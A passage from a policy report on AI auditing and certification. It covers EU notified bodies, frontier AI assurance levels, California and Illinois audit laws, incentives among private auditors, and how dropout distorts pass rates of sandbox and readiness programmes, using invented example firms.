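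Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states are behind in appointing the authorities that handle designations. To save time, the July regulation lets a body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. This does not help Firm B, because no product law on the list covers its software.

The shortage of auditors is likely to affect small firms first. The Act requires notified bodies to charge them less, so a fully booked body may earn more from a large client for similar work. Firm B can ask bodies in any EU country for quotes, but it can apply to only one at a time, because Annex VII requires it to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.

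### Assurance levels and the supply of AI auditors

The shortage of auditors extends beyond notified bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a system for auditing developers whose models are no more than a year behind the most advanced. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for such audits. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

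At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. At level 2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

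Neither example firm trains frontier models, but the levels help show what the firms' own audits can establish. Firm A's certification auditor samples records that Firm A has written. If a developer had invented a test report, the auditor might notice an odd date but would probably not rerun the test. A customer who expects certification to verify every detail is expecting something like level 4.

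Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Firm A could do this at no cost by stating in its bias report that the result applies only to version 4.2 of the screener, one named language model and thresholds within the tested range. A customer who moved the threshold outside that range would then know that the result no longer applied.

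The proposal lists expanding the number of audit providers quickly "without compromising quality" among its most urgent challenges. Its suggestions include an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, legal protection for good-faith auditors, and consortia that combine the skills of several organisations. It also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, similar to the one that oversees company accountants in the United States.

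Small and large developers both need people who can test AI systems, so more auditors would help small firms even if those auditors worked mainly for large ones. In the meantime, small and large developers may compete for the same staff, and a company with 500 million dollars in revenue can outbid one with 3 million euros. Illinois begins to require audits of large frontier developers on 1 January 2028, a month after the EU rules begin to apply to biometric systems.

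### California's voluntary scheme

California has tried to build a supply of auditors before making audits compulsory. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists a final text of fewer than 1,700 words, so much will depend on how the state's Government Operations Agency implements it. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the agency will set requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of the organisations it designates, and convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

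A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined two kinds of audit. One would verify that a system complied with state law, and the other would assess it against an advanced safety standard. The first could be more useful to a small developer because it applies to any firm with legal duties in California, regardless of how powerful its model is.

The agency appears to have until 2028 to settle the criteria, and a court could apparently treat an audit as relevant evidence without accepting it as proof of compliance. If so, a developer that volunteered for an audit in 2027 would be paying for an assessment that might not protect it in a lawsuit and whose criteria might change within a year. It might still want the audit to satisfy a customer, but it should ask the auditor which criteria will apply and what happens to the result when the state publishes its own criteria.

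AB 1405, the companion law that creates the register of auditors, also sets standards for their transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Small developers may benefit most from the register, since a firm of 20 people has no procurement department to check an auditor's background. But a register can't show whether an auditor is good at testing CV screeners, so the firm still needs to ask for examples of similar work.

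California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to place evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies and whether to define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The second question matters more to small firms, because a definition written for the largest companies could easily become what every customer expects.

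### Can auditors judge without agreed standards?

Illinois made audits compulsory before anyone had agreed on detailed criteria for them. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry coalition, objects that the law would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Rep. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replies that both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms can do the audits.

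Didech's reply is about whether there are enough auditors, but TechNet's complaint is mainly about what they should look for. Even with enough competent auditors, their conclusions could differ. The law itself provides a better answer by requiring auditors to check whether a developer has complied with the safety framework that it wrote and published. That gives them a criterion, although not a demanding one. If a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, the auditor can look for the tests. But if it promises to "take appropriate measures", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and TechNet's objection applies in full.

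The same problem can arise at a small firm even if no frontier law applies to it. Firm A's release procedure requires a signed test report, which an auditor can check in minutes. If the procedure required "adequate testing" instead, the result would depend on the auditor. Until a standard specifies the details, a small developer can reduce the uncertainty by writing its own rules precisely.

### Would private auditors compete on quality or on price?

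Even with agreed standards, someone has to choose and pay the auditor. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants governments to set standards for safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers could join voluntarily in return for partial protection from liability. A verifier that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Supporters also expect competition among verifiers to improve how safety is measured.

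Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023, in which the private regulators could also impose their own penalties on developers.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl argues against relying on licensed AI auditors, comparing them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. Generous agencies gained customers at once, while the losses came years later and fell largely on other people. Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost.

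Scholl's second argument is that the buyer of an AI system may not want a strict audit, because someone else may bear the harm. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they would suffer in a fire. Recruiters buy Firm A's screener, but applicants suffer if it ranks them unfairly, so a recruiter might be content with any certificate. Scholl's argument is therefore stronger for Firm A than for a product that mainly endangers its owner.

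Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

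One remedy is to assign auditors at random. Scholl notes that this idea came up in discussions of rating agencies, but it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive improvement. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing a client. To help small developers, the fund could also charge companies according to revenue, although large companies might object to paying for their smaller competitors.

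European rules allow some competition among auditors but limit its worst effects. A provider may choose any notified body with the right designation, but a body that refuses to approve a provider's quality system must tell the other notified bodies, so Firm B couldn't hide a refusal by applying elsewhere. In certification, the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering shorter audits, though neither rule ensures that auditors ask difficult questions.

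Scholl's warning applies most directly where these limits are missing, as when a customer accepts a certificate from any company that calls itself an AI auditor. A small firm under financial pressure will be tempted by the lowest price. If Firm A needs a six-day audit and one certifier offers to do it in two, the firm should ask how the certifier justified the reduction and whether the certifier is accredited to audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Otherwise, a customer could later ask the same questions and reject the certificate, and Firm A would have to pay for a second audit.

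## How many firms drop out, and why it matters for the evidence

Some firms will give up long before their first audit, and others will give up rather than pay for a second. A published pass rate leaves out firms that never reached an auditor, so it can make a readiness programme look far more successful than it was.

### Where firms leave

A drop-out is a firm that starts preparing for an audit, or holds a certificate, and leaves before the next stage. It can do so at six points:

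- Enrolment: the firm signs up but never starts work.
- Self-assessment: it stops before it has worked out which rules apply and what is missing.
- Repair: it knows its gaps but doesn't close them.
- Audit: it never books the audit, or fails and doesn't try again.
- Certificate: it passes, then loses or gives up the certificate between yearly checks.
- Renewal: it lets the certificate expire.

Applicants that a programme turns away are not dropouts, because they never entered, and neither are firms that are merely late. Firm A postponed its certification audit by two months, and a programme that stopped tracking firms on the original date would wrongly count it as a dropout.

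In this invented example, 40 small developers enrol in a programme:

| Stage | Firms | Share of previous stage | Share of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol | 40 | | 100% |
| Finish self-assessment | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| Finish repairs | 18 | 60% | 45% |
| Take the audit | 12 | 67% | 30% |
| Pass | 9 | 75% | 22.5% |

The organiser could truthfully advertise a pass rate of 75%, but 22.5% is the more useful figure for a firm deciding whether to enrol. If only six of the nine renewed their certificates three years later, that figure would fall to 15%.

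Counting firms at each stage also shows where help would do the most good. Coaching that helped all 12 audited firms pass would add three successes. Raising the share of firms that finish repairs from 60% to 90% would add four or five, if the extra firms then did as well as the others. They might do worse, because firms that get stuck on repairs probably had more to fix.

### How drop-out distorts the results

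Nobody knows how the 28 firms that never reached an auditor would have done. The pass rate across all 40 firms would have been 22.5% (9 firms) if all 28 had failed and 92.5% (37 firms) if all had passed. The firms that stayed were probably better prepared, which would put the overall rate below 75%, but some of those that dropped out may have been excellent firms whose customers lost interest.

Knowing more about the firms that dropped out would narrow the range. Suppose five of the 12 firms that left during repair had found a flaw they couldn't fix, and four of the six that finished repairs but skipped the audit had passed a full practice audit. If those five would certainly have failed the audit and those four would certainly have passed, the range would shrink to between 32.5% and 80%.

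Survivorship bias means judging a whole group by the members that remain, and it can make useful help look harmful. Suppose 80 firms apply for help and a lottery gives it to half of them. Of the 40 helped firms, 20 reach the audit and 12 pass. Of the other 40, 10 reach it and 8 pass. The pass rate among firms that reach the audit is 60% with help and 80% without, but 30% of all the helped firms passed, compared with 20% of the others. The help kept weaker firms going, and some of them failed the audit. An evaluator should therefore calculate pass rates from all the firms in each group, including those that dropped out.

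Counting that way requires a much larger study. With 58 firms in each group, a study could detect a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 75%, but only if every firm reached the audit. If only 30% did, the same improvement would be a rise from 15% to 22.5% of entrants, and detecting it would take about 420 firms in each group, far more than 27 national sandboxes of Spain's size could supply.

Drop-out also raises a programme's cost per success. At 15,000 euros of support per entrant, the invented programme spends 600,000 euros, or about 66,700 for each of its nine successes. If that support were split into 3,000 euros for self-assessment, 7,000 for repairs and 5,000 for audit preparation, and the programme paid only for stages that firms began, it would spend 420,000 euros, or about 46,700 per success. But if four of the nine firms would have passed without help, only five certificates are additional,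 and the original programme paid 120,000 euros for each.

Surveys of certified firms have a similar problem because they leave out the firms that gave up. If the nine successful firms spent 200 hours each on repairs, and the 12 that gave up had already spent 400 hours each, a survey of certificate holders would lead Firm A to budget 200 hours.

### Completion figures from AI programmes

Two regulators, Spain's digital ministry and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), have published enough to compare entrants with finishers. The ministry ran the sandbox for high-risk systems, and the MHRA's AI Airlock is a sandbox for medical AI.

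| Programme | Applied | Entered | Finished | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025–26 | 44 | 12 | 11 | Not given |
| AI Airlock, pilot, 2024–25 | About 40 | 5 | 4 | Insolvency |
| AI Airlock, second phase, 2025–26 | 51 | 7 | 7 | |

In total, 22 of 24 entrants (92%) finished. The regulators picked the 24 from about 135 applications, so they aren't a random sample of AI developers. Even a random sample this small would be consistent with a long-run drop-out rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%. For the pilot, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the product had to be ready for testing, so a firm that needed months of repairs would not have got in. Firms that wanted to test on data or in a hospital also had to bring their own data and test environment.

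*El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, does not explain why one of the 12 systems did not finish. It describes the last phase as support for compliance, while the English version, from the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, calls it verification. The 11 diplomas therefore show that firms stayed to the end, but may not show that any system passed a check.

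According to a notice from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025), "up to 18 SMEs and 6 start-ups" were expected at the sandbox's first meeting, so the figures probably describe participants, not applicants. The English version is less clear about this. It is still unknown how many of the firms finished.

Small firms submitted most of the applications to the Airlock pilot, with about 44% coming from firms with fewer than 10 staff and another 33% from firms with 10 to 50. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five, one of which withdrew after going into administration, a UK insolvency process. The regulator reported the withdrawal, but later counts leave out that firm. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* web page now counts 11 innovators across the two phases, which is the four that finished the pilot plus the seven from the second phase. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), an entry in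 a database of sandboxes, lists four firms as accepted for the pilot. Anyone working from that entry would calculate a completion rate of 100%, when the correct rate is 80%.

Micro and small enterprises submitted 76% of the 51 applications in the second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Some of the seven candidates only took part in expert workshops, which are easier to finish than a hospital trial. Finishing also doesn't show that a firm would pass an audit, since in the pilot the regulator's team did not review the firms' technical files or assess whether the products met the law.

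Other AI programmes publish less. The AI Verify Foundation's summary of Singapore's paired-testing pilot does not give the number of organisations that applied or withdrew. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs the financial sandbox, has received more than 370 applications involving AI or algorithms and accepted 48% of them, mostly into an advice service. The FCA's ten-year review of its innovation services gives, for several sectors but not for AI, the share of accepted sandbox firms that went on to test. The FCA's yearly metric *DI-M01* records another 132 applications in 2025/26 to a new service called the Supercharged Sandbox, but it counts only applications.

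None of these programmes was set up to end in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a notified body's approval, so they provide no figures on how many small AI developers take or pass an audit, or later keep and renew a certificate.

### Fuller records from the financial sandbox

In the FCA's own sandbox, which has run since 2016, the share of firms that continue towards a wider launch depends on whether the count starts from those that applied, were accepted or finished testing. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reports that "around 90%" of firms that finished testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. Only 75% of accepted firms had finished testing. The first round had 69 applications and 24 acceptances, according to the FCA's answer to a freedom of information request (2026). So 18 firms finished and about 16 were heading for launch, which is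 67% of the firms accepted and 23% of those that applied.

The two documents give different numbers of accepted firms. The 2017 report counts 50 over the first two rounds, and 41 of them (82%) had tested or were still testing. The 2026 answer gives 24 and 31, a total of 55, which would lower the share to 75%. The FCA does not explain the difference. Five firms may have withdrawn soon after acceptance, or the counting rule may have changed. The regulator's public list of accepted firms can't show which explanation is right, because it names a firm only once testing begins. A researcher who used that list as the starting cohort would miss every firm that left before testing.

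Later figures are lower. In the FCA's ten-year review, the share of accepted sandbox firms that tested was 67% in financial inclusion, 60% in compliance software, 44% in wholesale finance, 36% in retail lending and 25% in fund tokenisation. The categories overlap and some are very small (fund tokenisation works out at roughly 17 accepted firms), so the ranking means little. Still, in three of the five, most accepted firms did not test.

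The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* reports that 60% of firms that completed testing made "positive progress", a category that includes winning industry recognition. If three quarters of accepted firms completed testing, as in the first round, that would be 45% of accepted firms.

The dropout between acceptance and the start of testing is the finding that applies best to AI. Nine firms accepted in the first two rounds could not test, some because they failed to secure an agreement with a partner. Firm A depends on its model supplier in the same way, and Firm B needs someone to lend it a building. The other findings apply less well because the financial firms were mostly trying out new products. Firm A already sells its screener and will have to comply with the AI Act from December 2027 whether or not it finishes a programme, so it has a stronger reason to stay.

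### What other certification schemes can answer

The FCA's sandbox does not issue certificates, so it can't show which firms give them up. Longer-established certification schemes are a better guide to this, as long as the comparison accounts for who demands the certificate and what a firm loses by leaving.

| Scheme | Who demands it | What leaving usually means | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
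| ISO 9001, quality management | Customers | The firm sells on without a certificate | Firm A's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| EU medical device certification | The law | The maker withdraws the product from the EU | Firm B's notified body assessment |
| CMMC, US defence cybersecurity | The US military, in its contracts | The firm gives up some defence work | A vendor with one demanding customer |
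| GlobalGAP, farm practices | Supermarkets and other buyers | The farm sells to less demanding buyers | A start-up whose subsidy ends |

ISO 9001 is the closest match for Firm A's standard, because the two share a structure and a three-year cycle. But poor results after a company gives up ISO 9001 don't show that the certificate had been helping, since a company in trouble may stop paying for it to save money. A convincing study would have to compare firms that were doing equally well before some of them gave it up.

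Medical device makers face the same kind of barrier as Firm B, since they can't lawfully sell a product that needs a certificate without one. But a manufacturer with 30 devices can drop the three least profitable and stay in business. A study that counted only firms would miss those withdrawals, while one that counted products would exaggerate the effect on firms. For a software company with a single product, the two counts are the same. The EU also tightened its device rules in 2017 and made manufacturers with older certificates apply again, so withdrawals since then are partly due to the rule change and not only to the ordinary cost of certification.

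CMMC makes certification a condition of some contracts. A small supplier that decides not to bid will never appear in an assessor's files, so a useful count of dropouts has to start with the firms that held defence contracts before the requirement took effect. Counting dropouts among Firm A's competitors poses the same problem, because some may stop selling to large customers without contacting a certification body.

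GlobalGAP is the most relevant comparison for subsidies, because donors have paid for small farms in poorer countries to become certified. The most useful figure is how many farms still hold a certificate a year or two after the funding ends, which a high pass rate during the funding would not predict. Even a good figure would apply only partly to AI developers, since small farms can share one certificate through a producer group and unrelated software firms normally can't.

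### Why firms leave

Firms can most easily admit to dropping out because of cost or lack of staff time. Deloitte (2018), reporting on the FCA's sandbox, found that most start-ups underestimated the time and resources they needed to prepare, and how hard it was to run a test while serving existing clients. Some firms in the Airlock pilot also took longer than they expected to write their test plans. The pilot's insolvent firm is only a loose example of dropping out over cost, because the MHRA does not link the insolvency to the sandbox work.

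Delay can end a project even when the firm has enough money. A partner may not sign, or a standard or notified body may not be ready in time. The FCA's ten-year review mentions TrustElevate, an identity-checking company that submitted a test plan but never ran the test. The review gives no reason, and the company still sells age verification.

Some firms leave because their product has changed. Around a third of the firms that tested in the FCA's first round used what they learned to change their business model significantly before launch. If Firm A dropped its screener and kept only the document reader, it would no longer need most of its EU preparation, so it would be sensible to leave a programme for high-risk systems.

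A firm may also find little demand for its product. One company in the FCA's sandbox, where every participant must have an exit plan, used its plan because too few consumers signed up. Learning this in a small trial is much cheaper than learning it after building a full quality system.

The fifth reason firms drop out is a serious flaw in their product. Suppose Firm B's trial produces ten times as many false matches for one ethnic group as for another, and three months of retraining don't help. Abandoning the product lowers the programme's success rate, but it also spares the people the system would have misidentified.

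Whether an exit is a good outcome depends mostly on what happens to the product. If Firm A gave up its audit to save money, applicants would bear the risk of its screener's unexplained 5-point gap between men and women unless the firm also withdrew the screener.

### What a programme should record

Spain has already shown how to publish this kind of information, though only for the firms it turned away. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) names every rejected system and gives one or more of seven coded reasons for each:

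| Reason for rejection | Systems |
|---|---|
| Below a minimum score | 11 |
| Application did not show that the system was high-risk AI | 9 |
| Good enough, but not among the best two in its sector | 8 |
| Second system from the same firm | 1 |

These codes are more informative than a rejection rate. Tinámica's CV-selection tool scored 50.9 points and lost its place to two other hiring products, the weaker of which scored 54.0. A product like Firm A's could therefore be turned away for lack of room. Nine applicants did not show that their systems were high-risk, although the programme was meant only for such systems. This suggests that some developers struggle with the first step of self-assessment, or at least with documenting it.

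The list is incomplete. The file numbers run to 44, but the decision lists only 41 systems, 12 accepted and 29 rejected, and doesn't explain the three missing numbers.

Organisers could use similar codes for firms that leave after entering. For each one, they should record:

- the date, the stage, the firm's size and the product
- the main reason, once in the firm's words and once in its adviser's
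- the faults still open on that day
- whether the product is on sale, and to how many customers
- the money and hours the programme had spent
- what had happened a year later, such as an audit elsewhere, a relaunch or closure.

Unresolved faults need their own entry because a firm that has found a serious flaw has a reason to write "lack of resources" instead, since a written admission could count against it in a later lawsuit. Organisers would get more honest answers if they kept individual replies confidential and published only totals. In a sandbox of 12 firms, however, a total of one can identify the firm, so national authorities would do better to pool their figures.

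For the invented cohort, a complete entry might read: "40 enrolled, 12 audited, 9 passed. Of the 28 that left before the audit, 9 cited cost, 6 lack of demand, 5 a changed product, 5 a serious flaw and 3 delay." If the five firms with a serious flaw took their products off the market, and the five that changed their products no longer needed the audit, at least 10 of the 28 exits were reasonable. The nine firms that left over cost are the first to follow up, starting with any still selling the same product.
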